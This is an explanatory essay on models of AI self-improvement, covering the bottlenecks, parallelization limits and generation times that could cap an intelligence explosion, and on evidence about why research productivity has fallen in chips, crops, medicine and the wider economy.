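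Acceleration might also be temporary, in what has been called a "growth spurt". Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. However much they improve that one, training as a whole can become at most twice as efficient. The process they can improve may also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double in speed. A laboratory could see its research accelerate during such a spurt and wrongly conclude that the acceleration would continue.

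AI can also contribute to its own improvement through slower economic loops. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data that make the next system more capable. This already happens within individual AI companies, and it could sustain acceleration without any improvement in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on the algorithmic loop partly because the larger economic loops take longer. Their rough calibration puts the algorithmic loop's current strength below the threshold, but rising.

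### Bottlenecks

A self-improvement loop weakens when research also depends on something that doesn't grow with AI labour. How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of the other input if σ is above 1, but not if σ is below 1.

Suppose that research combines equal amounts of AI labour and human labour, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and a fixed number of people. Doubling the AI labour would raise total research effort by a third. Ten times as much AI labour would raise it by 82 per cent, and an unlimited amount would only double it. If σ were 1, ten times as much AI labour would more than triple research effort, and there would be no upper limit.

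The bottleneck becomes more severe as AI labour grows. At first, 1 per cent more AI labour adds 0.5 per cent to research effort. Once there is ten times as much AI labour, another 1 per cent adds only 0.09 per cent. If β is 0.4 and there is no duplication, progress accelerates only while 1 per cent more AI labour adds more than 0.4 per cent to research effort. In this example, the acceleration would end after AI labour had grown by 50 per cent. Models that assume the feedback stays as strong as it was when measured can therefore overstate how long the acceleration will last.

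People could be a bottleneck if AI systems can do most research tasks but lack the judgement to choose good projects. Another possible bottleneck, which Newman raised, is *experiment compute*, the computing power used to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether experiments need to grow along with the systems that companies train. If they do, this bottleneck would tighten even faster. High-quality data could also run short, although some researchers think that most progress in algorithms has let systems learn more from the same data.

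Faster automation can relieve the human bottleneck by leaving people fewer tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough.

Tadepalli models the pace of self-improvement by separating efficiency (how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). He objects to models that treat a large number of weak researchers as equal to a strong one, which imply that enough first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

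Acceleration in Tadepalli's model requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with fewer and fewer resources, but the pace of research is limited by the people doing the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task but has no more labour to do them with. For example, an AI workforce equivalent to 100 researchers is still equivalent to at most 100 after it learns to do every task.

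The requirement for capability is demanding but possible to meet. Suppose again that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, and that AI labour doubles with each doubling of the technology. If σ is 0.5, each doubling must also let AI take over more than 24 per cent of the tasks that still need people. If σ is 0, so that no amount of work on one task can make up for too little on another, the figure rises to 43 per cent. AI never takes over every task in this model, yet progress can accelerate without limit because the human share keeps shrinking.

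Tadepalli's distinction improves on the simpler models, but within each task his model still treats doing the work better as equivalent to doing more of it, which is the problem he identifies. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training new systems, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration.

### Too many researchers at once

Even if nothing else were scarce, a very large number of researchers might have trouble working together. The growth law allows for duplicated work through λ, but assumes that the loss is equally severe at every scale. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would always make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers with today's tools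 could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and then try again.

AI research has similar delays. Many steps in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones, so extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also need to avoid repeating one another's work and to learn from one another's results. This should be easier for AI systems than for people, because new copies can start with all the knowledge of existing ones and can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects this to improve coordination greatly, but a one-time improvement can't keep up with a workforce that grows without limit.

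He therefore adds a term to the growth law for the technology of dividing up research and combining the results. If this technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology being researched, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it can support only ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise forever.

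This objection applies to adding researchers, not to improving them. Trammell notes that each AI system could become more intelligent, and that developers could eventually give AI teams more varied ways of thinking than human teams have. At present, copies of the same system tend to share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. No one has yet measured how quickly the technology for coordinating research improves, so his model shows that the usual forecasts are incomplete, but not that they are too high.

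### Why faster-than-exponential growth can stay finite

In the simplest model, efficiency reaches infinity by a finite date whenever r is above 1. If β is 0.4, the first ten doublings take 7.2 years, the next ten 3.6 years, the next ten 1.8 years, and so on, so all of them finish within 14.4 years. After 90 doublings, efficiency would be doubling in less than a day. But the equation leaves out the time an AI system needs to design, train and test its successor before it gets any benefit from it.

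Ord calls the time for one full round of the loop the *generation time*. Suppose a system starts with a capability of 10 and squares it every six months. Its capability reaches 100 after six months, 10,000 after a year, and a number with more than a thousand digits after five years. This growth is far faster than exponential, but capability is still finite because there have been only ten rounds, each adding a finite amount. For the same reason, capability stays finite at any given time in any loop whose generation time can't fall below some minimum, however much each round adds.

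To reach infinity by a finite date, a system must complete infinitely many rounds before then. Ord takes an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. As in Yudkowsky's chip example, AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, the total is:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

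The total time is finite because the generation time shrinks so quickly. If successive rounds took 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and ¼ of a year, the total would grow without limit, and the system would never reach infinity. If the rounds do shrink fast enough, the size of the gain from each round matters little, because adding the same fixed amount every time would be enough to reach infinity in a finite time.

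If each new generation of computers takes some minimum time to design and make, Solomonoff's model gives extremely rapid exponential growth instead of infinite speed after four years. Suppose the minimum is three months. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3 months. After four years the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed multiplies by 16 each year.

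Burtsev finds a similar limit in his model. The effect of a small improvement can grow by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number in each development cycle, however much research a laboratory does. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect could grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. Faster growth would require a shorter cycle or stronger feedback.

Ord estimates that an AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, whereas improving the main stage of training takes months and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. The quick improvements affect only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out if the slower parts stayed the same. Ord therefore thinks growth faster than exponential is much more plausible than growth that reaches infinity.

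### Phases and ceilings

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at roughly the present pace. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls, so growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can't fall further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. This sequence assumes that each generation improves on the last by about the same percentage. Smaller gains per generation would make the fast phase slower or shorter.

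Where the ceiling lies matters as much as how quickly AI approaches it. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict every chaotic system. But progress might stop well before that point. Silicon chips may reach a limit far below what physics allows, and neural networks may reach one far below what the best algorithms could achieve on the same chips. Training data may contain too little about some skills, particularly those that people can't easily put into words. The first system to improve itself might have flaws that it never overcomes. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels of ability.

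Burtsev shows how acceleration could end before AI reaches such a limit. In his main example, the rate at which progress gets harder has doubled when AI is halfway to the limit, and it keeps rising after that. If feedback strength stays constant and the reproduction number starts at 3, the reproduction number falls to 1.5 at the halfway point and to 1 two-thirds of the way. Progress continues after that, but improvements no longer build on one another. A new approach to AI could raise the limit and start the process again.

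None of this means self-improvement would be slow or safe. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Ord thinks this alone could be dangerous.

### Efficiency and intelligence

Most of these models describe gains in efficiency more than in intelligence. Ord thinks the simplest one might still serve as a lower limit on what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that sped up progress more.

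This is a reasonable argument if AI can already do every part of the research as well as people can. If it can't, efficiency might improve enormously without producing the missing abilities. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current methods succeed where no such check exists. The models are built on the assumption that AI can do the research, or will take over the tasks at a certain rate, so their results can't be evidence for either.

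These models also assume that the growth law keeps the same form far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it. In the simplest model, λ and β are constants, so a researcher who measured them today could predict the whole future of the process. Ord shows that without this assumption, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out growth to infinity, because weak returns in one period can give way to much stronger ones later. An r above 1 today would still be some evidence of acceleration, but little help in predicting how long it would last.

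Researchers have to estimate r from the record of human research. Cunningham and colleagues do this by combining human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single measure of research effort. They assume that past discoveries make later progress harder or easier to the same degree, whichever of these supplies the effort. If more intelligent researchers can find ideas that any number of less intelligent ones would miss, a β estimated from human research could overstate how quickly progress would get harder for the more intelligent researchers.

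## Research effort and results in other fields

Models of self-improvement need a value for β, and most of the evidence about it comes from fields in which people did the research. In the best-known measurements, Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole American economy. They released a working paper in 2017 and published the final version in 2020.

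"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tested the assumption that research productivity stays constant, which Romer's model and many later ones share. It found that research productivity fell in almost every case.

### Measuring effort and output

In most of the cases, output is the technology's percentage improvement per year, and effort is research spending divided by the average wage of college-educated men. If spending were adjusted only for consumer prices, a laboratory with the same 100 scientists would seem to increase its effort every year, because wages rise faster than prices. Spending on equipment counts as the number of researchers it could have paid for.

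Measuring research effort by wages also adjusts for talent. If a growing industry has to hire less able scientists, it will presumably pay them less, so they will add less to its measured effort.

Far more people now go to college, which may have lowered the ability of the average graduate. If so, pay for an equally able graduate has risen faster than average graduate pay, and research effort has grown less than measured. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) therefore repeated the calculations in their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* with wages growing one percentage point a year faster. Research productivity in chips still fell, by 5.8 per cent a year instead of 6.8.

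The main results also assume no duplicated work (λ = 1). With λ at 0.75, productivity in chip research falls by 5.1 per cent a year. The only result that changed direction was for cancer research with effort measured by publications, where a slight fall in productivity became a slight rise.

### The chip calculation

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 35 per cent a year with continuous compounding. Bloom and colleagues treat this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. For companies such as IBM that also made many other things, they counted only part of the spending, based on the share of the company's patents that concerned semiconductors. Total effort grew 18-fold over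 this period.

If effort in 1971 is set at 1, research productivity is:

1971: 35 ÷ 1 = 35

2014: 35 ÷ 18 ≈ 1.9

Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8 per cent a year, halving roughly every ten years. If it had stayed at its 1971 level, 18 times the effort would have produced growth 18 times as fast, and the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014.

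The same figures give β, which compares the fall in research productivity with the improvement in the technology. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives about 0.2. Over the period, transistor counts grew more than a million-fold, or about 21 doublings, while research productivity fell 18-fold, or about four halvings. Each doubling in transistor counts therefore came with roughly a fifth of a halving in research productivity.

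The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. For the whole industry, estimates range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how the spending is added up. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth. Leaving out early firms that later disappeared would exaggerate the fall, and Bloom and colleagues tried to include them. Help from other fields, such as a discovery in materials science, would make the measured fall too small.

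Transistor counts are also a generous measure of output. The blog Nintil observes that transistor counts have kept growing exponentially while growth in other measures of chip progress, such as how fast a chip runs a single task, has slowed. Research productivity would have fallen further on those measures.

### The economy, crops, medicine and firms

The table gives the main results from the working paper. It has no β for medicine because Bloom and colleagues measured medical output in absolute terms, as new drugs or years of life saved.

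| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7 to 11 | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 9 to 16 | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 11 to 21 | 3.7 to 6.8 |
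| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | 21 at the fastest | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | −0.6% to −5.7% | 12 to 116 | |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | −6.1% to −10.1% | 7 to 11 | |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% | 10 to 19 | |
| Listed US firms | three decades, 1980–2015 | −4.5% to −14.5% | 5 to 15 | 0.9 to 1.8 |

For the American economy, output is measured as growth in total factor productivity. Effort is measured as investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort grew 23-fold while productivity growth fell by a factor of slightly less than two, so research productivity, the ratio of output to effort, fell 41-fold. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep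 growing at the same pace.

Total factor productivity is a poor measure of invention because it also rises when workers and capital move to better uses. The measure of research input is also questionable, since American firms benefit from foreign research. But the online appendix shows that counting researchers in other rich countries, or adding China and Russia, gives a similar or larger fall in research productivity. Neither problem is likely to explain a 41-fold gap.

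The economy-wide figure could also be misleading because a growing economy makes more kinds of product. The number of researchers per product might have stayed the same, and each product might have kept improving at a steady rate. Bloom and colleagues studied individual technologies to rule this out.

Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but research spending grew much faster. The table gives ranges because one measure counts only research on breeding better seed, while the other also counts research on protecting crops. Cotton is an exception because its research productivity rose on one of the two measures.

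To measure research productivity for diseases, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of scientific publications, counting either all publications or only those about clinical trials. Each cancer trial publication corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Research productivity for cancer had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas may become easier to find before they become harder to find. Publications are a weak measure of effort, since scientists may publish more papers without doing more research.

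The evidence from firms covers more of the economy but is less precise. Bloom and colleagues inferred new ideas from growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker, all of which can change for other reasons. A young company often grows quickly and then slows as it becomes large, which would lower its measured research productivity even if its research were going as well as before. They also left out any decade in which a firm shrank, although including those decades made little difference. When they measured output by sales, research productivity fell at most firms, but it rose at 22 per cent of those they could follow across two decades and 12 per cent of those they could follow across three.

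Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips have a much lower β. Bloom and colleagues explain that research effort grew unusually fast in chips because better computers were so valuable. How fast research productivity falls is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a field's problems get harder.

If λ is 1, self-improvement accelerates when β is below 1. β is well below 1 for chips, but well above it for the economy and in most of the crop figures. Other fields therefore give no single prediction for AI research, and much depends on which of them it resembles.

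### Drug discovery and Eroom's law

Drug discovery has the longest record of decline. Between 1950 and 2010, inflation-adjusted research spending per new drug approved in the United States doubled about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold increase. People in the industry call this Eroom's law ("Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards).

The decline happened while research tools were improving rapidly. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* lists DNA sequencing, automated screening of chemicals and computer-aided drug design among the methods that spread widely or became many times cheaper over the same period. The cost of sequencing fell even faster than the cost of computing. Cheaper tools may have slowed the decline, but they didn't reverse it.

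Bloom and colleagues found a slower fall because they divided spending by wages, which rose faster than prices. Between 1970 and 2014, research effort in the drug industry grew ninefold. New drugs per unit of effort fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, so the total fall by 2014 was fivefold.

Whether the recovery has lasted depends on the measure. Charles River, which does laboratory research for drug makers, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved 20 novel drugs in 2005 and 46 in 2025. But *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials between 2012 and 2023, puts the cost of a new drug at over $3.5 billion. It describes the recent trend as a stabilization in an industry that still faces difficulties.

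The consultancy Deloitte follows a smaller group of large companies. Its *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug from discovery to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. Even without adjusting for inflation, that is a doubling about every 13 years. Costs are therefore rising more slowly than they did under Eroom's law, but there is little sign that finding drugs has become cheap again. Much of the recent financial improvement comes from the GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. The expected yearly return on research spending was 7.0 per cent in 2025, but only 2.9 per cent without them.

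### Is a constant percentage the right benchmark?

DeLong, who asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark, added that innovations unsurprisingly do less for people's well-being now because people are so much richer. This partly supports using percentages. An extra $1,000 a year matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so steady gains in well-being may well require steady percentage growth in income.

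Bloom and colleagues concede that their definition of an idea is a convenience. They write that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They use percentages because the growth models they were testing do.

Self-improvement provides a better reason to measure progress in percentages. The percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency determines how many more AI researchers the same chips can run, whatever the starting level. Percentages are therefore appropriate for the models that rely on β, though this doesn't make them the right measure for crops or life expectancy.

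Guzey, Rischel and colleagues give a more detailed critique in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They point out that transistor counts alone can't show whether each idea raised the count by a percentage or by a fixed number. If it was a fixed number, research became 64,197 times more productive between 1971 and 2014, because the yearly increase in transistors per chip grew over a million-fold while research effort grew 18-fold.

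Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of changing how they measure progress from case to case. The study uses percentage gains for chips and crops but absolute gains for medicine, on the grounds that life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years. Yet crop yields also rose by a roughly steady amount each year. Guzey and colleagues argue that choosing whichever scale makes past progress look steady guarantees the result, because any growth in research effort then appears as a fall in productivity.

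The inconsistency is real, but it changes fewer results than this suggests. Crop yields only about doubled, so switching to absolute gains would offset only about a twofold fall in research productivity, while the fall for corn was between 12-fold and 50-fold. For cancer research from 1975 to 2006, Guzey and colleagues calculate that productivity would still fall 1.9-fold if gains in life expectancy were measured as percentages. The method also does not guarantee a decline, since it found rising productivity for cotton on one measure and for cancer before the mid-1980s.

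Guzey and colleagues can make medical research look more productive only by assuming that each additional year of life takes more ideas than the last. Under that assumption, researchers produced 1.2 times as many ideas per person in 2006 as in 1975. The assumption is reasonable, since the risk of death rises steeply with age, but it puts the growing difficulty into the definition of an idea, so that researchers find more ideas that each save less life. It doesn't change how much research the next year of life expectancy will take.

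Their criticism of the choice of fields is harder to answer. A study of computing a century ago would have examined mechanical gears or vacuum tubes, and it could have found steeply diminishing returns just before transistors replaced them. Progress may slow within every technology while people keep inventing new ones. Bloom and colleagues reply that the economy-wide figures include new technologies and still show a large fall in research productivity. They concede that research on entirely new products could be as productive as ever if all the extra effort had gone into improving existing ones, but they think this is unlikely in a growing economy.

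An estimate of β from one approach to AI, such as today's neural networks, may not apply if the approach changes. The economy-wide figure avoids that problem but depends on total factor productivity, which Guzey and colleagues reject as a measure of innovation.

### Inventions and growth

In their economy-wide figures, Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth instead of counting them directly. Their measure would therefore fall if ideas were as easy to find as ever but contributed less to growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses patents to measure ideas separately from growth. It matches American patents to Census Bureau records covering nearly all private employers outside farming, from 1977 to 2021.

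They first reproduced the original puzzle, finding that research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their starting level. Among publicly listed companies, which many earlier studies relied on, patents per dollar ended slightly lower than they began. Listed companies and manufacturers each hold a smaller share of patents than they used to, so studies limited to either group miss much of the change.

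Fort and colleagues also followed individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 per cent more on research tended to obtain about 2.5 per cent more patents. By 2012–2016 the figure was about 4.6 per cent. They also checked whether firms were obtaining fewer patents for reasons unrelated to their own spending, using 18 combinations of measures of research effort and patents. They found a clear long-term decline in only two of the 18.

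The link from patents to growth didn't weaken either. Between 1977 and 1982, if a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The decline since the early 1990s has been in the part of growth that firms' own patents do not explain. One possible reason, Fort and colleagues suggest, is that firms are benefiting less from one another's ideas.

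Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because firms keep some inventions secret and many patents are worth little. Fort and colleagues therefore also counted citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both measures rose per research dollar over the whole period, although breakthroughs surged with personal computers and the internet and then declined. The comparisons within firms can't establish cause, since a promising discovery might lead a firm both to spend more and to patent more.

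More importantly, Bloom and colleagues measured percentage growth per unit of research effort, not patents per dollar. Suppose a field has 1,000 ideas, and its 100 researchers add 100 a year. Later it has 3,000 ideas, and 100 researchers add 150 a year. Each researcher now finds 1.5 times as many ideas, but the stock grows by 5 per cent a year instead of 10. In the growth law, this happens whenever β is between 0 and 1. If the stock of American patents grew by more than half over these four decades, as it almost certainly did, then its percentage growth per research dollar fell.

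The patent results are therefore compatible with ideas getting harder to find in the sense that matters for the growth law. They fit much less well with a β of 3, which implies that each researcher finds fewer ideas even in absolute terms. If patents are a fair measure, the economy-wide β greatly overstates how quickly discovery gets harder, because it also includes whatever has weakened the link between discovery and growth.

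Writers on economic policy have drawn similar conclusions. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies the argument to AI. If low output per researcher were the only constraint on growth, adding many AI researchers would solve the problem, but it would help less if the constraint lay elsewhere. Nathan Goldschlag, who co-wrote the patent study, works for the group. Self-improvement is a somewhat different case, because an AI laboratory can use a better algorithm in its own research without first selling it. A weaker link between inventions and economic growth would reduce the revenue available for chips, but it wouldn't directly weaken the feedback from better algorithms to faster research.

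### The ability of the researchers

None of these studies was an experiment that gave some fields more researchers than others. Effort and technology grew together, so the fall in research productivity could come from harder problems, duplicated work or other causes. Bloom and colleagues mention two of these other causes: firms may be doing more research merely to protect their market position, and governments have cut back on basic research.

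The data also can't show what more intelligent researchers would have achieved. The method counts a scientist who earns twice the average wage as two researchers, so it treats greater ability as equivalent to more researchers. If a few exceptional people solved problems that no number of ordinary researchers could have solved, their ability would appear in the measured effort only as a larger wage bill.

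Chip engineers had steadily better computers, and drug researchers had far better laboratory tools. The measured declines in research productivity already reflect whatever help those tools gave.

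## Why research productivity falls, and which causes would affect machines

If research productivity has fallen because people take longer to train, AI researchers might avoid the problem, but they would face it too if the cause is that fewer easy discoveries are left. Economists have proposed several causes, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### The easiest discoveries come first

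Perhaps the simplest explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Nobody can invent the wheel a second time, so later inventors must find something harder. This is the fishing-out effect in its strict sense, and it would apply to any researcher, human or machine.

This explanation is hard to test because no one can list the discoveries that remain. The decline Bloom and colleagues measured fits it, but *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable*, an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, argues that the decline may just as easily mean that people have become worse at finding ideas.

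In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) analysed citations to 45 million papers published between 1945 and 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010. They gave each a score from −1 to 1, called the CD index, based on how later authors cited it. The score is high when later authors cite a paper without citing the work it built on, which suggests that the paper displaced that work. It is low when they usually cite both. The average score fell over time for papers and for patents.

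The index depends on complete reference lists, so this decline may not mean that major discoveries are running out. If a database is missing a paper's references, it can't show that later papers also cite the work that paper built on. The paper then scores 1 if any later paper cites it. Suppose this happens to 10 per cent of old papers and 2 per cent of recent ones, and all other papers score 0. The average score then falls from 0.1 to 0.02 without any change in science. In a reply to the study, Holst and colleagues argued that data errors produce much of the reported trend.

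*The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) separately objects that truncated and excluded data bias the patent results. It finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology. Average disruptiveness could still have fallen if the number of minor patents grew faster. Overall, the citation evidence seems too weak to show that major discoveries are running out.

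AI systems that do research might make discoveries that people have overlooked. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, mentions GNoME, an AI system that searches for new materials among combinations that people might find hard or costly to examine. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones, who devised the growth law.) A new way of searching gives researchers more easy discoveries to make, but those will eventually run out too.

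### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Benjamin Jones (2008) proposed a cause that has more to do with researchers than with the problems. Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that "one must first climb up their backs", which takes longer as knowledge accumulates. Researchers can study for longer, but this leaves less of their lives for research. They can also specialize more narrowly, but then they need colleagues to supply what they don't know. For example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor developed the idea for the microprocessor but needed a third engineer, Federico Faggin, who knew how to turn it into a working chip design.

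Jones tested this with American patents from 1975 to 1999. Patents don't give inventors' ages, so he matched names and postcodes to a public website of birth dates, which gave him about 56,000 matches. These inventors aren't a random sample, but they show the same trends in teamwork and specialization as the rest. He found three changes over time:

- Among people who obtained their first patent between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at that patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.
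- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 categories of technology.
- Inventors working alone became about 6 per cent less likely each decade to switch fields between one patent and the next.

Cheaper communication might also have led to larger teams, so comparing fields is useful. Jones estimated how much knowledge lay behind each patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields with more underlying knowledge, teams were larger and solo inventors switched fields less often. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, while patents for amusement devices had 1.41.

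Inventors in almost every field obtained their first patent at an average age of about 29. Jones attributes this to career choice. People would avoid a field that required much more training for the same income, so fields with more to learn divide into narrower specialties instead.

The delay also appears among the most successful researchers. Benjamin Jones's *Age and Great Invention* (2005) found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did the work they are known for rose by six years over the twentieth century. They did not make up for the later start by being more productive after early middle age.

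These lost years can explain only a small part of the decline in research productivity. If a researcher would otherwise have worked productively from 24 to 54, a six-year delay removes a fifth of that time, but research productivity in the American economy fell 41-fold. The burden of knowledge could be a major cause only if narrow expertise and the difficulty of working in teams reduce productivity much more than the delay does, and those effects are harder to measure.

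AI systems that do research would avoid most of this burden. People must each learn from scratch, whereas a developer can train a system once and copy it. A single system can also draw on many fields, which Benjamin Jones thinks may be an essential advantage. Training may cost more as knowledge grows, but that cost is spread across all the copies. However, a system can't learn from text what nobody has written down.

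In Benjamin Jones's growth model, the burden of knowledge slows growth in much the same way as fishing out. An estimate of β from human research may therefore include both effects, which would make it too high for researchers that don't have to learn existing knowledge from scratch.

### Less able recruits

Research productivity could also have fallen because the average researcher has become less able. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the number of researchers in the United States grew sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and that their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, this expansion would have brought in less able people.

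Ekerdt and Wu had no direct measure of ability, so they inferred it from earnings. In a national survey of graduates, people who left research had earned about 8 per cent less than those who stayed. People who moved into research from other graduate jobs had earned about 20 per cent more than their colleagues in those jobs. If the people who switch are those who were nearly undecided between research and other work, this suggests that borderline researchers are less able than the average researcher.

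Most of the estimated decline comes from the growth of college education. Graduates' earnings became more spread out as more people went to college, which, in the model, implies that the additional graduates were less able. The model estimates that researchers' average ability fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. A later version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data up to 2021, also finds that ability halved.

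If λ is 1 and productivity grows by 1.5 per cent a year, allowing for the fall in ability lowers Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of β from about 1.7 to 0.93. In the simplest model of self-improvement, progress would slow down at the first value and speed up at the second. But these estimates are for the whole American economy, and β may be very different for AI research.

The result depends on the strong assumption that the whole increase in the spread of graduates' earnings came from changes in who went to college and who became a researcher. Earnings also became more unequal among workers without degrees, though by less, so something else may have been widening pay gaps. If so, ability probably fell by less than half. Ekerdt and Wu reply that other influences could have narrowed the spread, in which case their estimate would be too low.

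Some evidence that doesn't rely on earnings supports the same conclusion. In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu find that inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 40 per cent fewer citations than those who first patented in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. Scientists and engineers in a national survey begun in 1997 also had lower test scores than those in a survey begun in 1979, while other workers showed no such decline. Ekerdt and Wu accept that the burden of knowledge could explain part of the result for inventors.

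Even if ability did halve, selection can't explain most of the decline in chip research productivity. A halving over 57 years is a fall of about 1.2 per cent a year, whereas Bloom and colleagues found that productivity fell by about 6.8 per cent a year.

Selection wouldn't affect AI researchers, because the millionth copy of a system is as able as the first. The effect of selection on human research should fade once researchers' share of the workforce stops growing.

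### Duplicated work

If 18 times as many people work on chips, some of them will probably repeat one another's work. If λ is 0.75, this stepping-on-toes effect cuts research productivity roughly in half. Something else must explain the remaining ninefold fall.

In Benjamin Jones's model, researchers spread out across areas because each expects to earn less in a crowded one. Copies of an AI system have no such incentive unless someone provides one, though they can share results more easily than people can.

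Sharing results also takes work. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, notes that a group may achieve more than any of its members and still need more total work than a single system with the same combined resources. He cites a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, that OpenAI announced in September 2026. Roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent per hour. A human team of that size would struggle to work this way, but we can't tell from these figures how many agents were trying the same thing. AI researchers could probably reduce duplication, but it is unclear by how much.

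### Slow experiments and regulation

Some research takes time however clever the researcher is. Crops need a growing season, and patients in a trial may need years of observation. Testing can also cause research productivity to fall, because it often becomes more demanding as a technology improves. For example, when a new drug has to beat a treatment that already works well, the expected benefit is smaller. Detecting a benefit half as large takes about four times as many patients.

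Regulation could have a similar effect. If a government requires larger trials or more safety tests, each new drug takes more work even if drugs are no harder to discover. This may be important in medicine, but it is unlikely to be the general cause, because research productivity also fell sharply for chips, which don't need comparable approval before they go on sale.

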